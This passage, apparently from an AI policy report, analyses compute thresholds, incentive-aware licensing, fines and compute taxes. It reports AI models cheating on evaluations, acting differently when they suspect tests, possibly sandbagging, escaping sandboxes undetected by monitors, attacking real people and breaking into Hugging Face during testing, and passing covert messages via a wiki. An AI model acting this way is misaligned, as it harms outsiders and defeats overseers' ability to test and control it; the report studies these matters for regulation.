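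This is probably enough for a government that can fine a domestic company for false reports. It is less suitable for an agreement between rival countries, because a government that wanted to cheat could help its companies hide their records. Shavit's scheme was designed for this harder case, and it requires trustworthy chips as well as accurate records.

### How well compute tracks capability

Even a perfectly verified figure for training compute is useful only if it indicates what a model can do. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that it is now a much weaker indicator. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took under $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a report on Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for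 pacing the frontier*. Many took far less, according to 机器之心.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better training methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today could be matched with about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in two years. A fixed threshold would then fail to cover a model just as capable as one it used to cover. Kaplan also suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier in the future without any single training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

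backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get them by leaving out the later stages of training. backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replies in a comment that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$.

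If Nesov is right, California's threshold still covers the very top of the range. It would also still cover Anthropic, because under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer by training even one model above the threshold. But the law's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to models below the threshold, however capable they were.

Nesov's guess also shows how little outsiders know. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on November 30, four days before Anthropic published its figures, the former White House AI adviser estimated that leading models took roughly $10^{27}$ FLOP. That may be true of a few models, but Anthropic says people usually overestimate how much compute its models take. A regulator that sets a threshold from public estimates could easily set it too high.

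### Compute as a first filter

The usual reply is that a compute threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are, so a rough number may be enough. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". EU law lets a developer argue that its model should not be classed as a systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and lets the Commission class a model below the threshold as one.

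This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers just have some paperwork to do. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody looks closely at models the filter misses. The Commission's power to add models helps only if someone notices that a model is dangerous and tells the Commission. California's remedy is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and legislators then decide whether to act.

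A lower threshold would miss fewer models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. Sacks objects that a threshold this low would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. Legislators could address much of that objection by lowering the compute threshold only for companies above a certain revenue, a test California already uses to define large developers.

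### Alternatives to a fixed compute threshold

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It reflects improvements in methods as well as compute, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The figures below, from 机器之心's account, show one reason. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

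| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make their loss look worse, for instance by changing how they end the first stage of training, with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan also worries that a loss limit would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be harder to align.

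A threshold could instead use the capability score. This is closer to what a regulator cares about, and to lower the score, a developer would usually have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. But developers wouldn't know in advance whether the rules will apply, because a model can't be scored until it exists.

Scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on the original index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. A threshold of 155 would fall inside that range. Test conditions matter too. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings but OpenAI's with the settings available to the public. A rule would have to specify the settings and when testing happens. In November 2026 Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for its best released one, so testing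 only at release would have missed the most capable model the company was using.

Another option is a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took $10^{27}$ FLOP, the threshold would be $10^{26}$ FLOP, and it would rise without new legislation if developers trained larger models. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But a developer would need to know its rivals' figures to tell whether it was covered, and those figures are usually secret. A regulator would therefore have to collect them and publish the threshold in advance.

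A relative threshold is also based on the assumption that the most dangerous models are always among those trained with the most compute. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous after more capable models appear. The compute needed to train such a model falls as methods improve, so a threshold meant to catch it should fall over time, whereas a relative threshold could rise.

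Spending thresholds avoid some of these problems because they apply to the company rather than to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for thresholds based on yearly research spending, and their case looks stronger after Anthropic's disclosure. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A company can therefore use a very large amount of compute over a year even if no single model takes very much. Research spending or the company's total compute would capture this, whereas the EU's count for each model leaves out most exploratory research.

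Spending is also an imperfect measure, because the same research costs more in some countries than in others, and a company that gets cheap chips from a partner may appear smaller than it is. Spending also doesn't show which of a company's models need testing. A regulator could use yearly spending or total compute to decide which companies to cover, then require those companies to run a standard set of capability tests on every model above a low compute threshold, such as $10^{25}$ FLOP. To close the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded, the regulator would also need the power to add a low-spending company based on its models' test results.

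## Measuring safety when developers can game the test

Regulators can use compute and spending to decide which developers to cover, but neither measures how safe a model is. To reward safety, a regulator has to test models, and a test covers only a sample of their behavior. A model that fails 10% of the time can get through 20 prompts without a mistake. The developer has usually run many more tests of its own, so it knows better than the regulator whether the model deserves to pass.

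### A license that only good firms want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, make use of that private knowledge. Their regulator offers a bet that is worth taking only if a firm's model is good enough:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of licenses.
2. A firm that wants to enter the market pays a fee, $C$, and picks a license.
3. The regulator tests the firm's model.
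4. The results determine what the license is worth, up to a cap, $R$.

In the paper's main version, the license caps the price the firm may charge for its service. A schedule of penalties would work much the same way.

The menu has to meet two conditions. Let $\pi$ be the value of a license and $E[\pi]$ its average over all the results a firm's model might produce.

- **Obedience:** for a non-compliant firm, $E[\pi] \le C$ for every license on the menu, so the firm can't expect a profit.
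- **Feasibility:** for a compliant firm, $E[\pi] > C$ for at least one license, so the firm has a reason to enter.

If both hold, non-compliant firms stay out and compliant ones come in, even though the regulator never learns for certain which is which.

A hypothetical rule requires a model to fail on fewer than 10% of prompts. The firm pays a fee of 1, and the license pays out only if 20 test prompts produce no failure. A model that fails exactly 10% of the time passes with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12.2%, so with a payout of 8.22 the firm breaks even on average.

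| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9% | 0.32 | −0.68 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9% | 15.2% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 35.8% | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| 1% | 81.8% | 6.72 | 5.72 |

Both conditions hold, but only on average. The firm at 9% would lose its fee 85% of the time, and even the firm at 1% would lose it 18% of the time. A startup that couldn't afford to lose the fee might stay out despite having a good model. A non-compliant firm that overrated its model and entered anyway would have up to a 12% chance of passing.

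That 12% is the fee, $C$, divided by the payout, $R$. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator can turn a statistical test into a license as long as the chance of wrongly passing a non-compliant model is no more than $C/R$. If the payout were 100 times the fee, that limit would be 1%.

The license can also pay out gradually. The firm starts with a stake equal to its fee and bets part of it on each prompt. Under the 10% rule, it might gain 5% of its current stake for each pass and lose 45% for each failure, so a model that fails exactly 10% of the time would break even on average. The firm would end with 2.65 times its fee after 20 passes, or 1.39 times its fee after 19 passes and one failure. Betting the whole stake on every prompt is the same as the all-or-nothing license, in which the stake reaches 8.22 times the fee after 20 passes and falls to zero at the first failure.

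### How much a sample can show

With 20 prompts, the typical chance error in a measured failure rate near 10% is about 7 percentage points. A regulator would need about 5,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing a model with a 9% failure rate and only a 5% chance of passing one with a 10% failure rate.

Testing for rarer failures takes more prompts. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 prompts, a tester needs to run about 3,000 prompts without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Licenses based on such tests therefore work much better for frequent faults than for rare catastrophes.

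These calculations assume each prompt is drawn independently. Suppose instead that all 20 prompts covered one topic, picked at random from ten, and that a model always failed on one of those topics and never on the others. The model would still fail 10% of the time overall, but it would pass the test 90% of the time and earn an expected 7.4.

The scheme would also fail if retests were free. A firm at 10% that could take the test ten times for one fee would have a 73% chance of passing at least once. If it had to pay for each attempt, it would not gain on average from trying again.

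### Rules that no license can enforce

Singh and colleagues' main theorem identifies which rules a license can enforce. The evidence distribution of a firm's model is how often the model would produce each possible test result. Obedience and feasibility can both hold if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Convex means any mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed means the set includes its boundary.

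Suppose a firm submits a mixture of two non-compliant models, choosing between them by coin toss. Its expected payout is the average of what the two models would earn. Obedience requires both to earn no more than the fee, so the firm can't expect a profit from any license. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant, feasibility fails. The regulator can't fix this by adding a license on which the mixture would profit, because at least one of the two models would profit from it too, which violates obedience.

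The rule has to require a failure rate below 10% because expected payouts change smoothly with the failure rate. If the rule allowed a rate of exactly 10%, the regulator would have to deny a profit to firms at 10.1%, 10.01% and so on, and would therefore also deny one to the firm at 10%.

A limit on one failure rate meets the theorem's condition. If the limit is 10%, models that fail 12% and 15% of the time both break it, and so does any mixture of them. A checklist of several limits usually doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a model must fail less than 10% of the time on each of two tasks. Model A fails 2% of the time on the first task and 14% on the second, while model B fails 14% and 2% of the time. Neither model complies, but a firm that switches between them at random, using each half the time, gets a failure rate of 8% on both tasks and passes.

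Switching doesn't reduce failures overall. If the two tasks are used equally often, A alone, B alone and the mixture all fail 8% of the time. (The firm could cut the failure rate on both tasks to 2% by sending each task to the model that is better at it.) But the regulator can't simply refuse the mixture, because an honest firm with a single model that fails 8% of the time on each task would produce the same results.

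Longer tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the regulator uses 1,000 prompts per task and the license pays out if neither task has more than 100 failures. A firm that fails at 10% on one task and never on the other passes 53% of the time, so the payout can't exceed 1.90 times the fee. A compliant firm that fails at 9.9% on both tasks passes only 32% of the time and would expect to recover about 60% of its fee. It would expect a small profit if the same payout depended on a test of either task alone.

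Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. The first is for the regulator to treat every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. In the two-task example, this would admit only firms whose two failure rates add up to less than 10%, so it would exclude an honest firm with a 6% failure rate on each task. With ten tasks, the ten rates would have to add up to less than 10%.

Alternatively, the regulator could limit a weighted average of the failure rates. An average limit of 10% would approve both A and B, each with a serious weakness. With equal weights, a limit of 5% would guarantee that neither task's failure rate reached 10%, but this is the same as the cautious rule. If the tasks belong to separate products, the regulator can avoid the problem by licensing each product separately. This is harder for a general-purpose model that performs both tasks.

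### The experiments

Singh and colleagues tried their licenses on three small problems, none of which involved a frontier model. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, they banned three distributions, such as one with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A firm then drew at random from all three, which made every outcome equally likely. The firm got a profitable license when the regulator compared its results with each banned distribution separately, but not when the regulator tested them against every mixture of the three.

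They also used Waterbirds, an image dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. A model with ordinary training often relies on the background instead of the bird. Singh and colleagues treated this model as non-compliant and one trained to do well on every combination of bird and background as compliant. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 images to calibrate the test, the compliant model's license grew to the cap, while the other model never earned back its fee. The difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

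That result is encouraging, but the regulator defined its banned set using a model trained in the ordinary way, so it had a good example of the fault it was looking for. A real regulator may not know in advance what an unsafe model's results will look like.

The remaining experiment tested fairness, measured as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The regulator set a limit of 0.6 and let simulated firms bet on their models, without listing the banned distributions. Firms began to take part only when their gap fell to about 0.45, because the test's simple statistic tends to overstate the gap. The license therefore kept out some compliant firms along with the non-compliant ones.

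### When the test doesn't match real use

A license of this kind rewards safety only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of simple questions and 30% of long tasks. If long tasks make up 5% of the test but 40% of real use, the model will fail about 2.5% of the time in the test and 12.6% of the time in use. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make the 2.5% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 12.6%.

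Developers can widen this gap without making the product safer. They can train on material that resembles the test or adjust a model until it passes. They could also submit one version and release another.

Models can also cheat without their developer's help. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at how models behaved in cybersecurity tests that asked them to find a hidden string of characters. Every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

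Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand, which delays the results. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI takes this to mean that training methods strongly affect cheating. Developers could therefore probably reduce cheating if they were penalized for it.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

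A model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to what a regulator needs. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

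Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that estimates how much thoughts about being tested affect the behavior of OpenAI's o3. Researchers edited the model's written reasoning and counted how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

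Effects of this size could make the 20-prompt license ineffective. Suppose a model failed on 5% of prompts it classified as tests and 12% of other prompts. It would break the 10% rule in use, but the firm's expected payout would still be 2.95 for a fee of 1. This could happen without the firm planning it, because training that rewards good behavior in test-like situations may teach a model to recognize them. Paying for test results gives developers more reason to train that way.

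*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that a model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training. Such a model could escape a rule that covers only models scoring above some level of capability.

Models sometimes behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to every failure rate.

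Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model thought the situation was simulated. An incentive scheme should do the same, or developers could explain away any failure by saying the model suspected a simulation.

The scheme also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research found no extreme misbehavior in early versions of the model. But the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Developers benefit from models that are hard to test if such a result counts as a pass, but have a reason to make testing easier if it counts as a failure.

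### Better tests and what they cost

Held-out tests use prompts that the developer has never seen, so it is harder to train a model to pass them. They are fairly cheap. If each prompt cost $100, a figure chosen only for illustration, 5,400 new prompts would cost $540,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. But a developer that hosts its own model can see the prompts as the tester sends them, so the tester needs new prompts for each test. Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to challenge an unfair prompt and for the public to judge the test. Even with new prompts, a model may recognize that a situation is artificial.

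Making a test more realistic can put outsiders at risk. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its July test, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. Testing without internet access protects outsiders better, but may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested.

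Giving outside testers deeper access to a model addresses evaluation awareness more directly. With ordinary access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Apollo Research wants testers to have the model's raw reasoning, versions with weaker safeguards, permission to fine-tune the model, and access to its internal activity. A tester could then find an internal pattern associated with the model suspecting a test, suppress it and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehavior increased. A regulator could base the payout on the worse of the results with and without suppression.

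The main risks are to security and trade secrets, because wider access to a model's internals creates more ways to steal the model. Apollo expects that testers could work in isolated environments, but researchers still have to work out the details. Apollo tests models for frontier developers, so it has a stake in this recommendation. Even with deep access, a tester whose income depends on the developer may also be reluctant to fail its model.

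Reading the model's reasoning is probably the simplest kind of deeper access, but it may become less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same test could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable, and warns that competition may push them toward designs that don't keep it readable.

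Monitoring after release provides evidence from real use. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, counts it as part of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations after incidents. Monitoring works well with the gradual license, because the regulator can keep updating the license's value as results come in. The regulator could also hold back part of the payout for a year, so that a firm whose model behaved well only in tests would lose money.

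Some harm happens before monitoring detects it. Monitoring customers' conversations also intrudes on their privacy, and it isn't an option for models with published weights. The searches can be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, which the company ran after an earlier search missed an incident. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

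Monitors can also miss sandbox escapes. In an AISI simulation, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

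If the payout depends on how few incidents a monitor detects, a developer can profit from a weak monitor. The regulator should therefore test the monitor by planting known failures and counting how many it catches. If it catches 60% of them and detects 12 real incidents, the estimated total is 20. The true number could be higher, since planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones.

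## Setting fines and audit rates

A developer that skips a safety test gains time and risks a fine. Since the work of Gary Becker in 1968, economists have analyzed such choices by comparing the gain with the average penalty. A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

$$p \times F > G$$

where $p$ is the chance that the regulator detects and proves the violation, $F$ is the fine, and $G$ is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

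In an invented example, a developer has €30 billion in annual turnover, and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, or €900 million. A required test would delay a release by eight weeks. Each week of delay costs the developer €50 million, so skipping the test saves €400 million. The maximum fine deters this only if $p$, the probability that the developer is fined, is above 44%. If $p$ were 10%, the fine would have to exceed €4 billion, or about 13% of turnover.

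The 44% is optimistic because it assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine and the developer pays at once. If the usual fine were a third of the maximum, €300 million, skipping the test would pay even if the regulator always found out. Appeals also help the developer by delaying payment. If it discounts future money by 10% a year, a €900 million fine paid three years later is equivalent to €676 million today, and $p$ would have to be above 59%.

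### How often to audit

Suppose inspectors audit 30% of releases and an audit reveals a skipped test 80% of the time. Audits alone then give a 24% chance of detection. If there is also a separate 30% chance that an employee, customer or victim exposes the violation, the total is

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.24)(1 - 0.30) \approx 47\%$$

which is just enough in the example. Without help from outsiders, inspectors would have to audit 56% of releases.

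Auditing rarely and fining heavily could save a regulator money, but it works badly when audits make mistakes, and safety tests are noisy enough to make this a real concern. If a compliant developer has a chance $e$ of being wrongly fined, complying no longer removes the risk of a fine, and the condition becomes $(p - e) \times F > G$. With $e$ at 5% and $p$ at 10%, the fine would have to exceed €8 billion.

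Frequent audits are more practical in frontier AI than in most industries because there are so few developers. If inspectors audited every major release and caught 80% of skipped tests, a fine above €500 million would be enough to deter developers from skipping them, leaving aside mistakes.

### Fines in current laws

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A young developer with little revenue could gain more than that by rushing a release, and would then be better off even if the Commission always caught it.

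The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, applies the same cap if a developer withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A lower cap for obstruction would have made hiding a serious violation cheaper than admitting it. The Act's highest fines, 7% of turnover or €35 million, are for prohibited uses of AI, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

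American state fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Maximum fine for the developer in the example | Detection needed to deter a €400 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | €900 million | 44% |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | €2.1 billion | 19% |
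| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Impossible for a single violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Impossible for a single violation |

The state fines are more reasonable than they look in the table, because much of what these laws require is paperwork. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company file a report, since not filing saves little money. But SB 53 also penalizes large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, and if following the framework would delay a release by weeks, $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of the delay.

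A developer can also make a violation harder to prove by writing its framework vaguely. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

### Whether EU fines reach accidents in testing

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and its first big case may concern models that had not been released. That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain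 under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the exemption probably means that the Act's reporting duty doesn't cover the breach.

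An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also maintains that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only internally. This point matters in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the breach.

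If the companies win this argument, $F$ is zero under the Act for anything a developer can plausibly call testing, and developers will have a reason to call more of their work testing. But fining every accident in testing would encourage developers to avoid fines by running easier, less realistic tests. The official's position is a reasonable compromise because it gives developers a reason to contain their models better without penalizing them for what a model does inside a secure test.

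### Penalties beyond a single fine

Legislators often set higher fines for repeat offenders. This spares companies that make one honest mistake, but when the maximum fine is fixed, it also makes the first violation cheaper. If the developer in the example faced €300 million for a first violation and €900 million for later ones, it would profit from skipping a test the first time. A regulator could instead fine a first violation heavily and then audit every release for the next two years.

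Exclusion from a market can cost much more than a fine. Soares reports that the AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. If the EU provides a fifth of the example developer's turnover, six months without EU sales would cost it up to €3 billion in revenue. Together with the €900 million fine, that would lower the required detection rate to about 10%. The true loss would be smaller because the developer's costs would also fall.

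Exclusion is harder to use than these figures suggest. A regulator may hesitate to impose it because it also hurts customers who depend on the model, and a developer that expects hesitation has less to fear. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut down the offending model and switched to another. A sales ban doesn't affect a model the developer never sold, so for such cases Pandit suggests restricting internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

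Personal liability penalizes the people who make a company's decisions. Under American law, executives who willfully certify false company accounts already face fines of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. A similar law could require a named executive to certify that the company ran its safety tests and reported the results accurately. The threat of personal punishment would matter even to an executive who expected to leave before the company paid a fine. But executives could protect themselves by not asking questions, so the law would also have to require them to make reasonable inquiries.

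### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees often know about a skipped test long before an inspector does. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

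Protection may not be enough for someone who could lose a career in a small industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, an employee whose evidence led to a €900 million fine would receive at least €90 million. But 30% of a $1 million fine is only $300,000, which may be less than the company shares the employee would give up by leaving. A fixed award would therefore work better under the state laws than one that depends on the fine.

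Large awards for tips may also attract weak claims and tempt employees to take trade secrets as evidence. A regulator can limit both problems by paying only when a tip leads to a penalty and by receiving documents confidentially.

Whistleblowers can't report what nobody inside the company has noticed. OpenAI has said it learned of the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

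### Fines that discourage reporting

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company that reports an incident may be giving the regulator the evidence for a fine.

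Suppose a developer discovers an incident and would be fined €900 million if it hid the incident and the incident came out. If there is a 30% chance of that happening, hiding the incident costs €270 million on average, so the developer will report it only if the fine for a reported incident is lower than that.

A discount of that size need not weaken deterrence. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can set the fine for a reported violation just below what a developer would lose on average by hiding it. The developer still expects to lose almost as much as before, while the regulator learns about every incident the developer finds and can act sooner.

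A developer that pays €270 million for each incident it reports can save money by looking less carefully for incidents. The regulator therefore needs a separate duty to monitor, with its own audits and penalties. It should also give the discount for self-reporting only if the report arrives before a victim or journalist reveals the incident, because otherwise developers could wait to see whether anyone noticed.

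Developers also need to know what to report. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. The code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI later filed a report with the EU, but the Commission's spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

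Soares notes another case, in which OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission's scientific advisers worry that many incidents go unreported. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, it could encourage reporting by stating how much it lowered the fine for what the company disclosed, or raised it for what the company withheld.

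### When AI does the compliance work

A regulator can also deter violations by making compliance cheaper, which reduces $G$. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, including searching models for weaknesses, running safety tests, watching for incidents and filing reports. If AI cut the test in the example from eight weeks to two, the developer would gain €100 million by skipping it instead of €400 million, and the detection rate needed to deter skipping would fall from 44% to 11%.

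O'Keefe and Frazier list some costs that would remain: physical security, tests that need human participants, and waiting periods fixed by law. If the rule required the developer to wait eight weeks, faster testing would not shorten the delay. Faster AI progress could also make each week of delay more valuable. At €200 million a week, skipping a two-week test would again gain the developer €400 million.

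O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their sample law would fine anyone who exported, without authorization, the weights of a model that makes it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to

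- wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- be available to every regulated company on fair terms
- produce a summary that a person could check

A compute threshold exempts small companies but does not limit costs for the rest. The trigger would limit costs for everyone and give software companies a reason to build the tool.

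O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models may arrive before the tool does. The accuracy requirement makes this more likely, because an examiner would have to try the tool on about 300 dangerous models without a miss, and there may not be 300 sufficiently different examples. The developers best able to build the tool may also prefer to delay the rule. A fixed date by which the law takes effect, with or without the tool, would limit the delay, but costs would be higher if the tool weren't ready.

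O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest inspecting companies less often if they properly use an approved compliance tool. In the example, a regulator could do this because a two-week test needs only an 11% chance of detection. But a company could give the tool incomplete information and still be inspected less often. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny such a company the reduced inspections, but someone would first have to catch it. The regulator should therefore keep some random audits and use them to compare what companies told the tool with their internal records.

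## Taxing computing power or trading permits for it

A tax or permit system charges developers for the computing power they use in ordinary activity, such as training a model or answering customers' questions. The regulator has to measure that use, but it doesn't have to prove that a developer broke a rule, as it would to impose a fine. Careful and careless developers pay the same for the same amount of computing power unless the charge depends on how safe they are.

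### Taxes, caps and uncertainty

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges a company for the harm its activity does to outsiders. If each unit of the activity causes $30 of harm, a $30 tax leads the company to give up every unit worth less than $30 to it. Under a cap with tradable permits, the government instead sets the total amount of the activity and issues permits for that amount. Companies that can cut back cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to companies that can't.

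A regulator that knew every company's costs could get the same result with a tax or with permits. Regulators don't know these costs, and Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice then depends on how fast costs and harms change.

Suppose a regulator wants an industry to cut 30 units of some activity. It expects the first unit to cost $1 million to cut and each further unit to cost $1 million more than the last, so the 30th costs $30 million. It can set a tax of $30 million per unit or issue permits for 30 fewer units. The true cost of each cut is equally likely to turn out $10 million higher or $10 million lower than expected.

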